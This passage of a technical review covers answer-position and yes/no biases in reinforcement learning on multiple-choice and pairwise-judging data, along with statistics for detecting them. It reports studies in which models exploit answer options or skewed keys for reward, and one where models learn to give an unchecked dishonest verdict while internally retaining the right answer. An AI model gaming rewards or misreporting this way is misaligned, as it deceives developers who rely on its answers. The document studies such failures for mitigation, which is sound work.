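|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 30% | 0.26 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.625 | 83% | 0.52 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.375 | 99% | 0.37 |

The adjustment gives the lone correct response the smallest advantage instead of the largest, because we would expect one success in eight from a model that is guessing or doing worse.

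Schumann and Riezler tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on five-option mathematics questions. A language model judged whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was valid. On multiple-choice versions of two other mathematics tests, the method raised the share of valid reasoning from 46.3% to 50.0% and from 71.2% to 73.5%. On the training dataset's own test questions, the gain was about one point. Accuracy hardly changed, and its largest gain was 0.8 points.

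In their unadjusted baseline, training on a multiple-choice version of MATH raised accuracy from 45.1% to 62.5%, but the share of correct answers with valid reasoning only rose from 45.7% to 46.3%. More than half of the model's correct answers still had invalid reasoning. On GSM8K, however, the share with valid reasoning rose by about 5 points.

The adjustment reduced variety, and the adjusted model was less likely to produce at least one correct answer in four attempts. The adjustment also assumes that a success rate above 1/n is a sign of real ability, which isn't true if the model has a shortcut. A model that always chooses A gets eight out of eight on every question where A is correct, so the formula would rate all of these questions as solvable. Weak distractors would cause the same error, because a model that only eliminates silly options also beats random guessing.

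### What the options give away

These experiments leave open how much information the options contain. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured it by giving 27 language models questions from 15 tests, with and without options. They define exploitation as the accuracy that remains unexplained after allowing for lucky guesses:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

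A_MC is accuracy with the options visible, A_FT is accuracy without them, and k is the number of options. If a model solves 60% of four-option questions without the options, and guesses on the rest when it sees them, it should score 70%. If it scores 90%, E is 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

All models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. Lucky guesses explained only part of this gain. The models also didn't usually calculate a wrong answer and pick the nearest option. Reasoning models did that in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with the options and wrong without them.

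Some of the gap probably comes from grading. A program checked the free-text answers by strict matching, so it could reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Raman and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping questions whose stored answers the program couldn't handle, but they couldn't rule it out for the models' answers.

In another experiment, they avoided the problem by showing models the options without the question. Most models still beat random guessing, and Qwen3-32B did so by 13 points. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question. A high score without the question doesn't always mean the test is flawed, because rejecting a physically impossible option takes real knowledge, though not the knowledge needed to answer the question.

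Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each set with a statement that no other option is correct. When models saw only the options, this cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. The lead shrank partly because reasoning models picked the new option 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Some treated the exercise as a trick question.

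Harder distractors did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options. Reasoning models generally gained more from seeing only MMLU-Pro's options than other models gained from seeing only MMLU's, even after correction for the number of options. This is consistent with the findings of Guo and colleagues, who trained models and selected distractors that fooled those particular models. But a developer can't assume a dataset is safe because its distractors are difficult for people or for other models.

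### Option content or option position

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) compare the content of the options with their order more directly. They tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on six sets of questions about videos, then removed or changed one part of the input at a time.

Without the video, the model kept about half its accuracy, but some of that came from guessing. It kept 29% of its advantage over random guessing, ranging from 12% to 45% across tests. On EgoSchema, which has five options per question, it scored 47.6% without the video. A simple rule that used only the wording of the question and options, with no language model, beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points.

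Shuffling the options or replacing the letters with numbers changed no score by more than 1.3 points. When Piercy and colleagues hid both the question and the options and asked for a letter, accuracy was close to chance, so any preference for particular letters added almost nothing to scores on these tests.

This suggests that in published tests, the content of the options usually reveals more about the correct answer than their position does. Raman and colleagues also randomized the order, so a pattern in the answer key probably doesn't explain their large gaps. But a stable score after shuffling doesn't show that a model has no position bias. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions before and after the shuffle, a model that favors A gains about as much as before on questions where A is correct and loses about as much on the others. Its score stays about the same even though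 many of its individual answers change.

Both studies also tested finished models without training any. During training, how much position reveals depends entirely on the answer key, from nothing when correct answers are spread evenly across positions to every answer when A is always correct. Position is therefore the more dangerous leak in a badly prepared dataset, but it is also easier to fix, because shuffling the options does not change their content.

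### Rewriting the questions or keeping them

The surest way to stop a model from exploiting the options is to remove them. According to Guo and colleagues, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded multiple-choice questions or turned them into open-ended ones. Nemotron-CrossThink converted the questions that made sense without options and filtered out those that didn't, such as "Which of the following..." questions.

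Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, developed a more elaborate conversion method called ReVeL ("Rewrite and Verify by LLM"). It sorts questions by the type of answer they need, then rewrites and checks each type differently. Where possible, the rewritten question still has a verifiable answer. They converted 20,000 questions and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL models, which take both images and text.

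The models trained on rewritten questions did as well on multiple-choice tests as models trained on the original format, and scored about 6 points higher on open-ended tests. Training on multiple-choice questions raised multiple-choice scores but lowered open-ended ones, which is stronger evidence against the format than a high multiple-choice score alone. Liu and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests overstated open-ended accuracy by up to 20 points.

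Guo and colleagues object that conversion discards the distractors, which experts often designed around common misconceptions. A model that confuses two diseases can learn from getting a question about that pair wrong. The researchers compared curation with three kinds of conversion, training on the same MedQA questions each time. The scores are averages over the five medical tests.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
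|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Multiple choice with curated distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Curation beat the best conversion for both models, by 1.7 points and 1.0 point. But four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favors models trained on that format, as one would expect from Guo and colleagues' experiments on option counts. On PubMedQA, the only test with short answers, Qwen2 still did best with curated distractors, but Llama scored 77.6% with them, slightly below its untrained score of 78.0% and the 78.8% it reached with rewritten questions.

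The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Curated distractors seem to help most on other multiple-choice questions, and rewritten questions help on open-ended ones. The studies also used different subjects, models and conversion methods. A fair test would train the same model on curated and ReVeL-style versions of the same questions, then measure its accuracy on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

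The argument about misconceptions also has a weakness. The 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that a model's wrong answer often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made. If so, penalizing a model for choosing a particular distractor may not correct the misconception it represents.

Converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones means discarding many of them. When Raman and colleagues filtered out questions that referred to their options or weren't complete sentences, MMLU-Pro shrank from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Their filter was crude and probably removed some usable questions, but a more careful one would still remove many. Using a language model to rewrite questions can also change their meaning.

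Open-ended answers are also harder to grade. Piercy and colleagues had two language models grade the same video answers as correct or incorrect, and the resulting accuracy scores differed by up to 11.9 points. In training, such disagreement would mean errors in the reward, and a model could learn to exploit the grader instead of the options. ReVeL limits this risk by using verifiable answers where possible, but questions that need an explanation will always be hard to grade.

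Developers could also keep the options but show them later. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to open-ended performance when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Piercy and colleagues tested systems that search through a video in several steps. When they revealed the options only at the final step, accuracy stayed within 3.4 points of the normal multiple-choice score in all 18 comparisons. Training this way would keep the letter check, which takes little compute, and prevent the options from guiding most of the reasoning. Neither study trained models this way, and a reasoning model could still start eliminating options once it saw them.

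The choice should depend mainly on what the model will be used for. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions, so for a general assistant, a 6-point gain in open-ended accuracy is worth more than a point or two on medical exams. It makes sense to rewrite the questions whose answers a program can check reliably, and to keep curated distractors for questions that need their options. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* does the reverse, turning open-ended requests into choices between two responses, where a blind guess earns the reward half the time.

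## Yes/no questions and pairwise judging

With two options, a blind guess earns the reward half the time, twice as often as with four. About 99% of groups of eight guesses produce an update, compared with about 90% for four options. Yes/no questions are the most familiar two-option case. Another is pairwise judging, in which a model picks the better of two responses. Its choice may then become the reward for training a second model.

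### When most of the answers are "yes"

Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 65% of the questions in a training set. On questions it can't solve, a model that guesses evenly earns the reward 50% of the time, while one that always says "yes" earns it 65% of the time. That gain of 15 points is the same as the gain from always choosing A when A is correct on 40% of four-option questions. But the push toward the favored answer is stronger with two options. If the model says "yes" with probability q, and P is the share of questions where "yes" is correct, the expected push on "yes" is

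q(1 − q)(2P − 1)

For a model that guesses evenly, this is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, twice the push of 0.0375 in the four-option case.

Knowledge limits the effect, as it does with four options. If knowledge multiplies the weight of the correct answer by κ, the preference for "yes" grows without limit only when P is greater than κ² / (κ² + 1). With 65% "yes" answers, the preference grows without limit in any model that would be right less than about 58% of the time without it. Models that know more settle at a balance point.

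| Accuracy without a preference | "Yes" rate on an evenly split test | Accuracy on that test |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 88% | 54% |
| 75% | 62% | 73% |
| 90% | 54% | 89% |

The second row is the most misleading because that model's accuracy on the training questions rises from 60% to about 66% as it learns to say "yes". A developer who watched only the training reward would see steady improvement.

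A model with this habit would often say "yes" both to a statement and to its opposite, as acquiescent survey respondents do. Respondents may do this out of courtesy or to save effort, but the model does it because "yes" earned more reward. If 65% of the correct answers had been "no", the same training would have taught it to say "no".

### Training runs that ended in one answer

Reinforcement learning has produced this kind of collapse in practice. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier model to read a solution to a mathematics problem, write a critique and end with "True" or "False". When more of the training examples were labelled False than True, the verifier tended to call every solution False.

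They then trained on equal numbers of True and False examples, and the results suggest that this verifier did not collapse. Its verdicts served as weights in a vote among 16 solutions to each problem. If it had called every solution False, all would have had the same weight, and the result would have matched a simple majority vote. With the smaller of two solvers, the weighted vote was right on 58.2% of problems and the majority vote on 55.7%. The researchers also restricted the balanced set to harder cases, so balance may not be the only cause.

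In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with predicting from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient would be readmitted. Without class balancing, a variant of GRPO predicted the more common answer too often. Their own version builds each training batch from equal numbers of the two classes.

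Some failures on two-answer tasks have other causes. *BinaryPPO* (2026) reports that removing a term that encourages varied outputs lowered one small Qwen model's average accuracy from 97.3% to 29.9%, and its accuracy on film reviews to 7.7%. A constant answer would score about 50% on an evenly split test, so these scores probably reflect something else, such as outputs that the checker couldn't read. Sampling the two classes equally helped but did not restore full accuracy.

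Even a balanced set can teach a model to always give the same answer if the two answers earn different rewards. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to say whether a short program was correct or buggy, and half of the programs were buggy. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, because the scorer did not check it. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model gave an input on which the program failed.

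Before training, 73.5% of one model's proposed inputs exposed a real bug. If b and r are both 1, that model earns 1 for calling a buggy program correct and an average of 0.735 for calling it buggy, so GRPO pushes it toward the false answer. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that a model would keep answering honestly if pr/b was greater than 1, where p is the share of valid inputs. No run above that threshold collapsed. Some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse, because the model's inputs improved quickly enough during training. When the researchers instead rewarded "buggy" at random, at the same average rate, every run below the threshold collapsed.

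They ran similar experiments with logic puzzles, where collapsed models gave the unchecked answer to nearly every puzzle. In one of these settings, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training, and it could still read the right answer from that activity afterward. The model had kept the information but stopped using it in its answers. Rewarding the honest answer too much also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. Developers therefore need to consider how much reward each answer receives as well as how often it is right.

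### Which answer models favor before such training

A model may already prefer "yes" or "no" before this kind of training begins. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish, all based on legal texts. A neutral version might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions ask whether the clause is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees.

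In English, all five models said "no" to the plain yes/no version more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral version, by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o's share of these answers rose from 37% to 63%. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and concluded that in English the models lean toward "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

Braun's own counts make the second part of that conclusion doubtful. A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers should be "yes". In English, four of the five models said "yes" 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o said it 49% of the time. By this measure, which resembles the one survey researchers use for people, most of the models leaned toward "yes".

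The neutral version also listed the equivalent of "yes" first every time. A preference for the first option would have made "no" look rarer in that version and exaggerated the later increase. Braun tested only one prompt for each version. The experiment is good evidence that wording changes the answers, but weaker evidence of a general preference for "no".

The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 English prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". In one prompt, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the model must judge whether it is true that he might be there. The researchers measured bias as a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct minus its accuracy on questions where "no" was correct.

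The results ranged from +84 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to −66 for a small Gemma 4 model. Even within the Qwen3 family, the direction changed several times as the models got larger:

| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | Bias toward "yes" (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | +84 |
| 1.7 | +53 |
| 4 | −57 |
| 8 | +28 |
| 14 | −39 |
| 32 | −17 |

The smallest model still had an overall accuracy of 54.8%, which looks like ordinary guessing. Hasan and colleagues therefore also reported the lower of each model's two accuracies. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0% on this measure, and a coin flip scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 57%. But they turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, so these figures may be poor evidence about models that reason before they answer.

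Small changes in wording could also reverse a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5% of questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but to 84.5% when the wording was "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". The second form often invites agreement in English, so some of the "yes" answers may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question.

### Judges that favor one slot

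A developer can train a pairwise judge by rewarding it for naming which response, A or B, people preferred. If the preferred response is usually in slot A, the judge can learn to choose A.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several judges by presenting each pair of responses in a fixed order and then in the opposite order. The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, a test of whether responses follow instructions, and the average gap between the lowest and highest accuracy across six tests.

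| Judge | PPE-IFEval, first order | PPE-IFEval, opposite order | Average gap over six tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 1.3 |

RRM-7B scored 51.0% when the order varied from pair to pair, about the same as guessing. If each fixed order always put the better response in the same slot, and the judge always picked one of the two responses, then it picked one particular slot about 73% of the time. Testing it in only one fixed order could have made it look like a fairly good judge or a terrible one, depending on the order.

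Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues' own system, writes a list of criteria for the request and then compares the responses against them. The team shuffled the order of the responses during training and credits this with greatly reducing position bias. But Rubric-RM, which also uses written criteria and had no reinforcement learning, was already almost as stable. Without a version of Rubric-ARM trained on unshuffled pairs, we can't tell how much the shuffling contributed.

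In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four LLM judges to compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The summaries of each article were similar in length, and the judges saw every pair in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, they picked the same slot both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, which means that swapping those summaries reversed the verdict.

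These rates alone don't prove a preference for a slot, because a judge that chose at random each time would reverse its verdict on half of the pairs. The direction of the reversals is better evidence. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot twice in 52.3% of pairs and the second slot twice in 1.0%. When the summaries came before the article, GPT-OSS-120b chose the first slot twice in 11.3% of pairs and the second slot twice in 12.3%, which looks more like inconsistency than a preference for either slot.

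The judges usually favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. This pattern held in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. A developer could therefore reverse a judge's preference just by moving the article.

Letting the judges declare a tie made their verdicts less consistent in six of the eight combinations, partly because they often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. In a different version, the judges assessed the summaries on four separate criteria. Allowing ties and having the judges write an analysis first then reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. However, they named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties. A developer using this method to choose training pairs would have to discard most of them.

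### From the judge's verdict to the trained model

A judge can prefer a slot without teaching the model it trains to prefer a position. Suppose a judge always picks the response it reads first, and a developer uses its verdicts to train a model. The model writes eight responses to a request, and the judge compares each with the same reference response. The result depends on how the developer arranges the comparisons.

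| Order of each comparison | Rewards for the eight responses | Effect under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| New response always first | All 1 | No update |
| Random order | 1 or 0 by chance | Updates follow luck |
| Both orders, averaged | All 0.5 | No update |

The writing model never chooses a slot, so it can't learn to prefer one from these rewards, and it learns nothing useful from them either. Real judges also pay some attention to quality, so an order preference would make the training signal weaker or noisier without erasing it. Xu and colleagues average both orders when they use their judge as a reward. For a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, they keep only the pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders.

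If a judge favors the response in one position, and responses in that position tend to share a trait, training can teach the model that trait. For example, a developer might compare responses from two models and always put the wordier model's response first. A judge that favors the first position would then reward wordiness, and the model trained on its judgments would learn to write more.

A model learning to choose between A and B can also pick up the preference directly. If the stored answers come from a judge that picks A 73% of the time, A will be marked correct on 73% of the training questions. By the formula for yes/no questions, a model that guesses evenly would get a push of about 0.115 toward A, about 1.5 times the push in the 65% example.

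Position bias can also enter through reward models. Most of them score one response at a time numerically, so they can't favor a response for its place in a pair, but the request itself may contain a list of options. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, moved the correct answer among positions A to D and examined how five reward models scored it. All five showed a position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. One older model strongly favored the last option.

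If a correct answer at D earns a higher score than a correct answer at A, training gives a model an incentive to favor D even when the answer key is balanced. Bottman and Oblomkov studied the same problem of unequal rewards, using verdicts on programs instead of letters. Fein and colleagues reduced the position bias in three of the reward models by removing one direction from their internal activity. They did not test whether a model trained on the biased scores would learn the same preference.

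*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of training with a language-model judge, provides indirect evidence that it might. On new questions, the trained model copied how often the judge answered and which kinds of question it refused. It picked up very little of the judge's knowledge of which answers were right, which corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Refusing a type of question is different from preferring a position, but both are simple habits that can apply to many questions.

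A judge can also lose an order preference during its own training. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a judge for creative writing, starting from examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. Claude gave the higher score to the first response about 60% of the time. The researchers kept only the pairs Claude judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 pairs and 1,000 examples. After supervised training on this balanced set, their judge had a significant preference for the second response, the opposite of Claude's.

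They then used GRPO to train the judge on pairs in both orders, and the share of verdicts for the first response gradually moved toward 50%. The earlier calculation predicts this shift for a model with some knowledge and a balanced answer key.

The share still varied from batch to batch, so Jia and colleagues added a correction. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favor the second response, correct verdicts for the first count 1.2 times as much as usual and correct verdicts for the second count 0.8 times as much. This visibly reduced the variation. But order can still matter when the average is 50%, since a judge could favor the first slot on some kinds of writing and the second on others.

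The finished judge agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in two tests of Chinese writing, but it was still useful as a reward. A writing model trained on its verdicts rose from 1.23 to 3.84 on the team's own writing test, while one trained with a conventional reward model reached 2.83. Jia and colleagues did not train a writing model with the earlier, biased judge, so it is unknown how much the more balanced verdicts helped.

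## Detecting a learned position preference

Rising accuracy does not rule out a position preference, because with a skewed answer key the preference itself earns rewards. A developer can check for the preference more directly by auditing the answer key, recording which letters the model chooses during training, reordering the options, changing labels and positions separately, and testing the model on another subject. The first two checks are easy enough to do for every training run, and the other three help explain their results.

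### Auditing the answer key

The developer can do the audit without a model by counting how often each position is correct. The counts should use the prompts exactly as the training program builds them, because the program may skip a shuffle that the dataset relies on. They should also be separate for each source and each number of options. For example, if four sources of equal size always put the correct answer at A, B, C and D respectively, the total would be even, but a model that could tell the sources apart could earn every reward by position alone.

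It also helps to calculate what simple rules would score. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* did this for 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. The correct answer was at A in 28.9% of them and at D in 21.5%, so always answering A would score 28.9%. Choosing the longest option would score 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words would score 30.1%, slightly more than always answering A.

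A skewed answer key gives the model a shortcut to learn, but doesn't show that the model has learned it. An even key doesn't rule out a position preference either, since the model may have had one from the start.

### Recording the letters chosen

During training, the developer can save the final letter of every response and track how often the model chooses A. Interpreting this rate requires the answer key. If A is correct on 40% of four-option training questions, a model with 67% accuracy and no position preference will choose A about 33% of the time. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the four positions, the same 33% would be a sign of a preference for A.

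A learned position preference shows most clearly on a separate validation set whose correct answers are spread evenly across positions. Mishra and colleagues used such a set to track how often each model chose option A throughout their biased training, and noted when the rate first reached 75%. The timing varied considerably between models and between random seeds. Detecting the rise early matters because the preference can become hard to reverse.

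The developer should read the letter from the model's written answer. Many older evaluations instead took whichever option letter had the highest probability as the first token of the response. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on four chat models told to reply with a single letter. The two answers differed in 10.2% of cases for Mistral-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B. Gemma scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers were more stable for every model except Mistral, for which the two methods were equally stable.

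The problem is worse when a model reasons before answering, because its first token usually begins the reasoning. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step, but read the letter probabilities before it had written anything. The model appeared to choose the first option, A, 94% of the time, with 45% accuracy. When they let it finish, it chose A 42% of the time, with 75% accuracy. Many of the questions had only two options, so A would have been correct about 40% of the time if the correct answers were spread evenly across the options. Someone who checked only the probabilities would have found a severe preference for A that barely affected the written answers.

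In RLVR the checker also scores the written answer, so this is the behavior that training rewards.

### Testing the letter counts

A chi-square test compares the observed letter counts with the counts expected if the model had no preference:

χ² = sum_k (O_k − E_k)² / E_k

Here O_k is the number of times the model chose letter k, and E_k is the expected number. The *PageRecall* system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions. If the correct answers are spread evenly, E_k is 12.5 for every letter. The statistic is (20.25 + 20.25 + 0.25 + 90.25) / 12.5, or about 10.5. With four letters there are three degrees of freedom, because the last count follows from the other three. The 5% threshold is 7.81, so the result is significant, with a p-value of about 0.015.

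This assumes an even key, but Chauhan's results show that the key was not quite even. After the majority vote over three option orders, the system answered 46 of the 50 questions correctly and chose D 20 times. At most four of those D answers were wrong, so D was correct for at least 16 questions. If it was correct for exactly 16 and the other 34 were spread evenly over A, B and C, the original counts give a chi-square of only 4.25, well below the threshold.

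The system may still favor D. When most answers are correct, the chosen letters mostly match the answer key, so this version of the test is weak at detecting a preference. The wrong answers would be better evidence, as they are in human exams, but there were only eight before the vote.

With enough answers, the chi-square test can give a tiny p-value for a small preference. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a 2026 study of how models handle international crises, one Claude model gave 29,580 answers to five-option questions with the options in random order. It chose A 22.1% of the time and every other letter between 18.8% and 20.0%. The p-value was about 8 × 10^−20, although the model chose A only about two percentage points more often than expected. Dividing chi-square by the number of answers gives a measure of the preference's size that doesn't grow with the sample. It is about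 0.003 here and 0.21 for the original *PageRecall* counts, assuming the correct answers in *PageRecall* were spread evenly across the letters.

### How many questions are enough

Before testing, the developer should decide how small a preference is worth finding. Suppose the expected option-A rate is p₀ and the rate to detect is p₁. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of questions needed is approximately

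n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% takes about 156 questions. The numerator is 0.849 + 0.401 = 1.25, and dividing it by 0.10 and squaring the result gives 156. Detecting a rise to 30% would take about 610 questions, while detecting a rise to 50% would take only 26. Fifty questions are enough to detect a rise to about 43%.

Accuracy is much less sensitive to a learned position preference than the option-A rate. By the earlier calculation, a model that starts at 67% accuracy and trains on a key with 40% of its correct answers at A would end up with an option-A rate of about 33% and an accuracy of 66%. Detecting the change in the option-A rate would take about 240 questions, but detecting the one-point drop in accuracy would take more than 17,000.

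The formula assumes one answer per question and an expected rate known in advance. If the developer estimates both rates by giving two models separate sets of questions, each model needs about 330 questions to detect the rise from 25% to 35%. If both models answer the same questions, they usually need fewer.

### One respondent, every version

Developers can test a model for a position preference by reordering the answer options, much as survey researchers do in split-ballot experiments. Survey researchers give each version of a question to a different group, partly because people would remember the question if they saw it again in another order. A model won't remember it if the developer sends each version as a separate request. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tests the same models on each question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random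 orders, and treats the answers as repeated measurements of fixed questions.

The two halves of a Gallup sample contained different people. A developer can give the same model the same question and change only the order of the options, which removes a large source of noise. The developer can also see which answers changed, whereas Gallup could see only average shifts.

However, many answers from one model are not the same as answers from many people. If a model misunderstands a question, it will probably misunderstand it every time. For n questions with m answers each, and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the answers are worth roughly this many independent ones:

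nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a model answers each of 50 questions eight times, the 400 answers carry less information than 400 independent ones. They are equivalent to about 89 independent answers if ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question, is 0.5, and to only 50 if ρ is 1. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* therefore based its confidence intervals on its 400 questions rather than on the 1,600 answers each model gave by answering every question four times.

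Testing one trained model on more questions gives a better estimate for that model. Estimating what the same training would do to another model requires more training runs with other random seeds, because the runs are the independent units. The closest equivalent of a split-ballot experiment is to train copies of one starting model on two versions of the same questions, one with shuffled options and one without, as Mishra and colleagues did.

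Some answers will also change when the order doesn't, because the model samples its tokens at random. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, suggest subtracting this background. They ask each question in six orders, then six times in the same order, and compare the shares of questions on which the answer changed:

excess from order = flip rate with reordering − flip rate with repeats

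Variation between repeated runs can account for nearly all the answer changes seen after reordering the options. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) compared pairs of answers from three closed models on MMLU questions. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the options stayed in the same order and on 1.6% when they were reordered. For GPT-6-luna, the figures were 16.8% and 21.0%, and it was the only one of the three models that clearly changed its answers more often after reordering than after repetition.

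*PageRecall* lacks this control. The vote changed four answers, all from wrong to right, and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, but the number of D answers fell by only two. Asking three times in the same order might have corrected some of the same mistakes.

### Measuring what changes

The simplest way to balance the order of the options is to rotate them. Rotating four options gives the orders ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, where the letters stand for the original options, so each option appears once in every position. The developer must match each answer to the option's content, because a model that always chooses the correct option will give a different letter in each order.

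For N questions, let z_q(s) be the content the model chooses on question q when the options are in order s, c_q the correct content, and A_j the model's accuracy when the correct option is at position j.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Spread of accuracy across correct positions | largest A_j − smallest A_j |
| Flip rate, F | (questions where z_q(s) changes with s) / N |
| Consistency | 1 − F |
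| Consistent accuracy | (questions where z_q(s) = c_q in every order) / N |

No single measure is enough to detect a learned position preference. Suppose three models each solve 67% of a set of four-option questions and differ only in how they answer the rest. Over the four rotations, they would score as follows.

| On the other 33% of questions | Average accuracy | Option-A rate | Accuracy with correct answer at A / elsewhere | Flip rate | Consistent accuracy |
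|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 75% | 50% | 100% / 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Guesses evenly | 75% | 25% | 75% / 75% | 32% | 67% |
| Keeps the same wrong answer | 67% | 25% | 67% / 67% | 0% | 67% |

The first two models have the same average accuracy and almost the same flip rate, but only one prefers A. The option-A rate and the spread of accuracy reveal the difference. The third model is perfectly consistent because it confidently picks wrong answers, so consistency alone doesn't prove knowledge.

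In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers when the researchers shuffled the options of law school admission questions. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which the researchers took as evidence of randomness rather than a position preference. But a model that favored option A would show the same symmetry if A was correct equally often before and after the shuffle. The researchers also found that the models chose the five letters about equally often, which is better evidence against a position preference.

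Accuracy can vary widely with the position of the correct option. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and showed models the options without the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last, which shows a strong preference for the last position. If the content of the options had no influence, the four accuracies would add up to 100%, because each would equal the rate at which the model chose that position. They added up to 142.7%, so the model also had some ability to recognize the correct option.

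High accuracy limits how large such effects can be. Every question on which the answer flips produces at least one wrong answer, so with K options and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A). At 95% accuracy on four-option questions, the limit is 20%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Strong models should therefore be tested on harder questions, because a test on easy ones may miss a preference that appears only when the model guesses.

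### Separating the skew from the flips

Ok and colleagues show how a common measure of bias mixes two things. It takes each letter's share of all the answers and calculates the standard deviation of those shares, which is zero when the model chooses every letter equally often. If the orders are balanced, a question on which the model keeps choosing the same content adds equally to every letter. Only the questions that flip can make the shares uneven, so

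standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × letter skew

The letter skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only for the questions that flip. The model in the table that answers A whenever it can't solve a question has a flip rate of 0.33. Its answers to the flipped questions are all A, so its skew is 0.433, the highest possible with four letters. Multiplying the flip rate by the skew gives a score of 0.143. A model with twice the flip rate and half the skew would get the same score.

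Ok and colleagues calculated both factors for 41 open-weight models on 12 tests. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Answers flipped mostly where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities, which suggests uncertainty. The skew instead followed the model's letter prior, the extra probability it gives a letter regardless of which option it marks.

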